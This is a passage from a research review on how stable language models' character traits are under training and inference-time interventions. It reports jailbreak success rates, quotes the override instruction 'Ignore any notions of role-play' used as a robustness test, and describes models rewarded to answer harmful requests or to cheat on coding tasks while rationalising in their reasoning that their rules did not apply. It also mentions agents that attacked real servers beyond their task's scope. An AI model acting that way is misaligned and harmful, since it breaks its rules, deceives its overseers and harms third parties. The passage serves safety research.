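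Two other studies recovered much of the loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, added a component that rewrote the user's messages as explicit instructions. They argue that the problem is communication, not ability. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, gave one copy of a model the whole task at once and trained a second copy of the same model, which received the task in pieces, to match the first copy's answers. This brought models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance.

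The teacher was the same model, so the model must already have been able to solve the problems. The training added the habit of handling incomplete requests properly, which one could reasonably call a skill. Chen and colleagues report that even the strongest models handled such requests poorly before this kind of training.

A loss of 39% is large compared with many of the changes in manner that researchers have measured over conversations. But besides lengthening the conversation, the experiments made the models act before they had all the information. In long coding sessions, by contrast, the earlier text sometimes improved a model's next tool call. These studies show that skills can be very sensitive to conversation, but they don't show that skills are more sensitive than social traits, because none of them measured warmth or sycophancy in the same conversations.

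### Lost or only unexpressed

A skill can seem lost when a model merely fails to use it. A test score depends on two things:

score = share of problems the model can solve × share of those on which it uses the ability.

If a model can solve 80% of problems and makes a full attempt at 95% of those, it scores 76%. If the second figure drops to 60%, the score drops to 48%, even though the model can solve as many problems as before. To find out which figure has changed, an experimenter can remove the "I don't know" option, put the whole task in one message or let the model reason in writing, since none of these changes helps the model with the content.

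In Luan and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the same change to a model's weights produced a large gain or a modest loss, depending on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. Reshaping Llama 3.1 8B's weights at α = −0.15 raised its score from 32.4% to 55.1% without written reasoning, but lowered it from 80.7% to 75.2% with written reasoning. The original model could evidently solve many more problems than it did when it had to answer at once.

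The distinction also affects how to judge the hypothesis. Any lasting change in what a model does by default is a change of disposition, but a lower score is a loss of capability only if the model can no longer do the task under better conditions. Someone who applies both standards will find social traits more fragile in almost any experiment, because a model that stops being candid by default has lost that trait even if it can still be candid under other conditions.

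We can compare social dispositions fairly with knowledge and skills in two ways. The first is to compare a model's default conduct with its default accuracy. By this measure, facts and skills are often easy to disturb too. The incapable Qwen model withheld answers it knew, and models given a task in pieces solved far fewer problems. The second is to compare how easily each can be restored. If one sentence in a prompt restores a model's willingness to disagree as readily as written reasoning restores its arithmetic, then neither was lost. The studies of arithmetic and conversation have tested recovery for skills, but few have tested it for social traits after the same disturbance.

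The evidence from the different disturbances is uneven, and the last column of this table rates only how well it supports a comparison between the three kinds of trait:

| Disturbance | Social traits | Facts | Skills | Strength for a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 1,000 random weights (untargeted) | Almost no change | Almost no change | Little change | Weak: the damage was too slight |
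| Reshaping the weights (untargeted) | Order of traits fairly stable, with some shifts | Scores fell by up to 28 points on a mixed test of knowledge and reasoning | Mostly fell, sometimes rose | Moderate: five models, but no figures for the size of trait changes |
| Rounding the weights (untargeted) | Main personality type mostly unchanged; readiness to answer "unknown" fell | More false information at 4 bits in an older model | Not measured alongside | Weak: separate studies and measures |
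| First-person reactions (directed at beliefs about the self) | Large changes, but sycophancy shifted in only one of three models | Little change, somewhat more in Qwen | Social reasoning fell by 4 to 18 points; others not tested | Moderate: repeated across models, but the training had a social target |
| Training for warmth (directed at manner) | Warmer, and less consistently more deferential | More errors in conversation; multiple-choice scores mostly flat | Arithmetic mostly flat | Moderate: the training targeted manner only |
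| Personality prompts (directed at character) | Moral judgement fell by up to 26 points | Small changes, larger when the prompt demanded carelessness | Effect on reasoning near chance in a 14-billion-parameter model | Moderate: effects depend on the wording |
| Editing or implanting a fact (directed at knowledge) | Not measured | Direct edits shallow; training on documents often deep | Not measured | None |
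| Giving a task in pieces (untargeted) | Not measured | Not measured separately | Fell by 39% on average, mostly recoverable | None, though strong for skills alone |

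## Training and running a model so that its character holds

Developers want a model's character to stay stable, whether or not it shifts more easily than the model's knowledge. They can train for this or intervene while the model runs. The largest companies publish the character they want but not the full training procedure. According to *Open Character Training*, Anthropic's method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, and OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a document that lists desired traits. The paper introduced an open version of character training, which other researchers have since tested.

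### Training a character step by step

The procedure starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. For example, the constitution for a humorous assistant commits it to finding some levity in serious subjects and joking about its own imperfections.

The second step is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answers the same prompts without it. The student then trains on these pairs of answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model. If y₊ is the teacher's answer and y₋ the student's own, let

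Δ = log P(y₊) − log P(y₋).

Training lowers the loss −log σ(β(Δ − Δ₀)), where Δ₀ is the value of Δ before training and β is a scaling factor, here 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69, when Δ equals Δ₀, and falls to 0.31 once Δ has risen by 10. The student gradually learns to answer as if it had been given the constitution.

In the third step, the model writes training data about its own character. It answers each of ten prompts 1,000 times, including one that asks for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, then trains once on all 12,000 texts. A Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and gave itself eight guiding principles. Details like these go beyond the constitution, so this step may fill some of the gaps that nostalgebraist sees in the assistant character, though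 with whatever the partly trained model makes up.

To test the result, the researchers added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 prompts and had a classifier guess which of the 11 personas had written each answer. Personas created by a system prompt often gave way to the ordinary assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the full training did best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual manner, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score on these continuations, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly. The last two rows show how often a judge model found the trained model's answers more coherent than the alternative:

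| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after an ordinary answer, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| The same, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the prompted persona | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than the steered persona | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The extra training on self-descriptions clearly helped the models recover their persona, but a single follow-up question is a much easier test than a hundred rounds of conversation. A classifier can also recognize sarcasm or rhyme from a few words, though recognizing these styles doesn't show whether a candid persona has kept its judgement.

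The project reports little or no loss of general capability, except in a malevolent persona whose constitution included instructions to mislead people. However, the detailed scores show larger changes in Qwen. Its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4% with a loving one, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, rose by more than 10 points. As with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training, a stable score for broad knowledge did not mean the model was equally accurate on other tests.

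Character training also works on dispositions that are not social. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) made models substantially more cautious when choosing between gambles. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution, and adding worked examples to it often worsened results. Gemma models took on the character much more readily than Qwen models, so a constitution that works on one model may not work as well on another.

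### Side effects on other values

Training one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous conference submission, took Qwen 2.5 7B models trained on 11 constitutions and scored each model on all 11. In each comparison, one model judged which of two others had answered a moral dilemma more in keeping with a constitution, without knowing which models they were. The scoring gave more weight to judges that scored well themselves, and converted each model's share of the total, t, into a rating like those used in chess:

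rating = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Nt),

where N is the number of models. A gain of 156 points therefore means that a model's share grew by a factor of 10^(156/400), or about 2.5.

That was the average gain on the constitution each model was trained on. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for goodness, a constitution about being honest and ethical. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered the goodness rating. The study attributes this to the original model already being near its limit for goodness, so almost any further training could only reduce it. This fits the fragility hypothesis, but a ceiling effect would produce the same result for any trait, social or not.

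The most worrying side effect came from training on sarcasm, which raised the misalignment rating by 140 points, compared with 115 for training on the misalignment constitution itself. Putting the sarcastic constitution in a system prompt did not have this effect. The judges saw the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance, while the trained version sounded more like quiet malice.

The ratings have weaknesses. A model trained to mislead people may be a poor judge of anything, and the study used one small model and one set of dilemmas. According to its appendix, the main comparison used the models after distillation but before the later training on self-descriptions, so it may not show how that training changes these side effects.

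The researchers tested how far a prompt can override training by giving prompts for three characters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) to models trained to have each of them. Training accounted for 95.2% of the variation in the loving rating that came from training or the prompt, but only 42.6% of that variation in the misalignment rating. A loving prompt removed most of the bad traits of the misaligned and sarcastic models, while a misaligned prompt hardly affected the loving model.

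This asymmetry is encouraging, but the misaligned prompt was weak. When the original model received it, it often declined to act on it, and its goodness rating rose. The loving character's resistance may therefore come partly from Qwen's earlier safety training.

### Whether a trained character survives more training

Developers usually keep training a model after character training, and later rewards may favour different conduct. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with five rules. Three rules were to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were preferences for certain cheeses and for America. The original model lacked these preferences, so the researchers could easily see whether the training had worked. The models learned from documents about the constitution, then from example answers, and finally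 from reinforcement learning, in which a judge model checked their answers against the constitution.

The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. In one experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps of training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind had risen from 8% to 82%. The character-trained models had reached 60%, and they caught up by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

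Character training delayed the change but didn't prevent it. The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, because models trained on a constitution without that rule changed about as slowly. Putting the constitution back in the prompt didn't restore the refusals.

Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. So a model can still express its character when it writes about itself, even after its behavior has changed.

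In the other experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on new programming tasks too, but they still cheated less than the original model on text tasks unlike those in training. The rewards also often weakened the preference for America, which was unrelated to cheating. Khursheed and colleagues did not test knowledge in the same way, for example by rewarding wrong chemistry answers for 120 steps. Doing so would presumably produce wrong answers too.

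Gentler training does less damage in some cases. Khursheed and colleagues cite work in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later training for capabilities. In another study they cite, models trained toward beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models that had received the same amount of other training, which separates the effect of the character from the effect of extra training. But they also cite cases in which later training for capabilities removed some of the effects of training on documents about good conduct, or in which a small share of conflicting data erased those effects.

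One suggestion is that rewards at odds with a model's character may have contributed to two recent incidents. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face even though they noted in their reasoning that this was outside the scope of their task. A Claude model justified its continued attacks on real targets by arguing that the targets were simulated. Neither incident isolates the effect of the rewards, but both show that a model can know a rule and still break it.

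### Training on a task without changing the persona

Developers often want to teach a model a skill without changing its character. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives (the formulas that training tries to minimize) on the same harmless tasks in arithmetic, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They then gave the models questionnaire items on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and measured the probability of answers typical of those traits.

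For Llama 3.1 8B trained on arithmetic, the persona hardly moved with small amounts of training, but the objectives diverged between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens:

| Objective | How it works | Endorsement of dark traits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to reproduce good answers | Rose most |
| DPO | It learns to prefer good answers to rejected ones | Rose |
| Inoculation prompting | Half the prompts also ask for some bad behaviour | Rose about as much as with supervised fine-tuning |
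| Conditional fine-tuning | A control token marks safe or unsafe behaviour | Rose less |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) | Supervised fine-tuning plus a preference term | No significant change |
| Divergence penalty | The model pays a cost for departing from the original | No significant change |

The loss with the divergence penalty is

task loss + λ × D, with D = Σ P(y | x) log(P(y | x)/P₀(y | x)),

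where P₀ is the original model and the sum runs over possible answers y. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ, which would reward divergence, but its description is of a penalty.) Suppose the original model gives a kind answer 90% of the time and a cruel one 10% of the time. If training changes this to 70% and 30%, D is 0.15. At 50% each, it is 0.51. Doubling the shift more than triples the penalty, so small adjustments are cheap and large ones expensive. But λ was only 0.001 in these experiments, so it is not obvious why such a light penalty kept the persona so stable.

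ORPO's loss is the supervised loss − λ log σ(Δ), where Δ again compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the supervised part keeps the model close to good answers while the preference part separates safe answers from unsafe ones. The rejected answers included unsafe ones that supervised training did not use, so the data differed slightly between objectives. But DPO also used such answers, and the model's persona still drifted.

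ORPO may also have preserved the persona partly by teaching the model less. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompting. A fairer comparison would train both models to the same accuracy and then measure their personas.

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a model from generalizing bad behaviour in its training data. The persona selection model suggests why it might work. Suppose a careless character is three times as likely as a careful one to give a flawed answer. Training on that answer then triples the odds of the careless character. If the prompt asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, and the odds would stay the same. In this experiment, however, the task answers were correct, so there were few flaws for the instructions to account for. Something other than flawed answers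 apparently made the persona drift during ordinary arithmetic training.

The persona result also doesn't clearly extend to safety. Averaged over all amounts of arithmetic training, jailbreaks succeeded on 11.5% of requests with the divergence penalty and 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning, although the paper describes supervised training as more vulnerable. Scores for emotional intelligence, toxicity, gender bias and truthfulness mostly stayed stable under every training objective. The dark traits may therefore be an unusually sensitive measure, or the models may have changed how they answered questionnaires more than how they behaved. All the models were small (2 to 9 billion parameters).

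### Staying warm with difficult users

Another approach changes the training conversations. Warmth training usually uses friendly exchanges that give the assistant no reason to refuse or disagree, so a model may learn that being warm means complying. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) lowered the user's agreeableness rather than the assistant's. They used GPT-4o to rewrite about 3,000 conversations so that the user was sceptical, blunt and hard to please, while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down.

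They first fine-tuned four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on existing conversations. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests:

| Model | Before training | After general empathetic conversations | After conversations with disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.3% | 89.7% | 51.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.7% | 88.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.0% | 75.0% | 36.0% |
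| SmolLM3 3B | 36.7% | 59.0% | 34.3% |

These datasets differed in more than the user's personality, so Cheung and Yang also made several versions of the same conversations. Rewriting only the user's side recovered much of the lost safety but left two of the models less warm than before training. Rewriting both sides made all four models warmer and safer than before training, though the advantage over ordinary warmth training was not statistically significant in Qwen. The method also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

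Cheung and Yang measured safety crudely, counting an answer as harmful unless it contained a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", which a warm, calming model might use for other reasons. They had also chosen low agreeableness in a pilot that used Llama and the same harmful requests, so the results from the other three models are better evidence. The method is a promising way to separate warmth from compliance with harmful requests, but its effect on sycophancy is unknown because they did not test whether the models stood by correct answers under pressure.

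### Limiting drift while the model runs

Researchers with access to a model's activations can hold it near its default character without retraining. The activation capping that Lu and colleagues developed replaces an activation h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. Despite its name, the method sets a minimum. If the projection h · v is at least τ, the formula leaves h alone. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ.

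For example, let the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold τ = 3. The activation h = (1, 0.5) has a projection onto v of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is 2 below the threshold. Capping adds 2v and gives (2.2, 2.1), whose projection is 1.32 + 1.68 = 3. The activation (4, 2) has a projection of 4, so capping leaves it unchanged, whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both activations.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections across their collected assistant and role-play answers, which was close to the default assistant's average. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. Capping worked best when applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, in the later part of each network.

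With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a character fell by nearly 60%, while overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence did not fall. But the researchers tried many settings and chose these for their results on the same kinds of test, so new tests might show a worse trade-off. Many jailbreaks would also still succeed, since even for the model with the lowest initial rate, 65%, a 60% reduction would leave about 26%.

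The researchers also replayed, with capping, some of the conversations in which models had drifted. Qwen no longer told the user who believed it was conscious that they had made a great discovery, and it encouraged the isolated user to contact other people. Llama treated a user's suicidal remarks as a sign of serious distress, whereas without capping it had endorsed leaving the world behind. The researchers selected these cases and reused the simulated users' original messages, so the users did not react to the new answers.

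Capping assumes that a single direction captures what matters about the assistant's character. But when Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end of this axis, its manner did not recover. They steered at one layer instead of capping at several, so the result doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' findings on harmful answers, but it does show that a normal reading on the axis doesn't guarantee normal behaviour.

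Users and companies without access to the activations can insert a reminder. Ding and colleagues' version, which they call an anchor, is a short exchange of about 78 tokens. One message tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about its relationship with the user. Another asks for a one-line computer command and gives an example. To test whether the wording mattered, they also inserted exchanges of the same shape about unrelated subjects. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's average scores in ten coding sessions, where 3 is fully assistant-like:

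| Text inserted | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Examples of short note headings | 1.90 |
| Examples of unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Examples of numbered summaries | 2.16 |
| The anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions, placed before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and almost half of the anchor's gain. Any brief, orderly exchange seems to partly reset the model's manner, perhaps because it resembles the start of a new task. On requests for strictly formatted output, the anchor did barely better than the unit conversions, with 90.2% of answers correct against 89.4%. When nothing was inserted, 82.1% were correct.

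The content of the anchor still mattered for personal questions, and its effect lasted for at least 100 further messages. However, the anchor tells the model to disclaim preferences, and answers that do so score higher. The anchor can also push a model well past its default instead of restoring the manner its developer gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after meaningless filler and 3.00 with the anchor, which made it more impersonal than it was without any drift.

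### What a fixed character costs

Methods that keep a model's character stable can also preserve its faults. For example, a penalty for departing from the original model can protect a good character during arithmetic training, but it also makes a bad character harder to correct. Suppose a model flatters users 60% of the time, and its developer retrains it with this penalty and a reward that is 1 point higher for candour than for flattery. By the preference-training formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analysed, the odds of flattery fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^(−β), where β is the weight on the reward relative to the penalty. With β = 1, the retrained model flatters 36% of the time. If the penalty is ten times as heavy, β is 0.1 and the rate is still 58%.

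Suppressing sycophancy can make a model worse at accepting well-founded corrections, because both behaviors partly rely on the same weights. Leaving out training that harms a model's character can also weaken its skills. For example, when Anthropic dropped the business training it had used for Opus 4.7, the next version fell for scams more easily.

Legitimate role-play is harder to protect because it uses the same ability as many jailbreaks. A novelist who wants a scene in a murderer's voice and a user who assigns a criminal persona to get harmful instructions both need the model to leave its default character. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, requests to write in a particular author's voice were among those that moved models away from the Assistant. Capped Qwen still played a corrupt information broker but steered the user toward lawful alternatives. That would be right for a real request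 but could ruin a crime story. The tests that showed no loss of capability did not include fiction or role-play, where one would most expect a loss.

A firmly trained character can also be hard to adapt when a user has a good reason to ask. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, system prompts asking for malice or just sarcasm hardly changed the model trained to be loving. Developers want a model to resist requests for malice, but someone writing a comedy sketch might reasonably want sarcasm. The anchor has a similar drawback. A reminder that the model has no opinions about its relationship with the user may suit a coding session but could sound cold to someone who has just described a bereavement.

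A test of stability should therefore include cases where the model ought to change. One simple score is

S = (share of justified requests that change the behaviour) − (share of unjustified ones that do).

A model that never changes and one that always changes both score 0. A model that adapts to 90% of justified requests and 60% of unjustified ones scores 0.30, the difference between the two rates. One that adapts to 70% and 10% scores 0.60, although it adapts less often overall. The score gives equal weight to refusing a justified request and adapting to an unjustified one. That would be wrong where one unjustified change could do serious harm, so a developer should also report the two rates separately.

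Ma and colleagues already apply this idea to facts by training on both empty pressure and good evidence. Training for character could use a conversation in which a user asks for blunter feedback on a business plan, and later asks the model to call the plan sound when it isn't. The model should become blunter as asked but keep its judgement of the plan.
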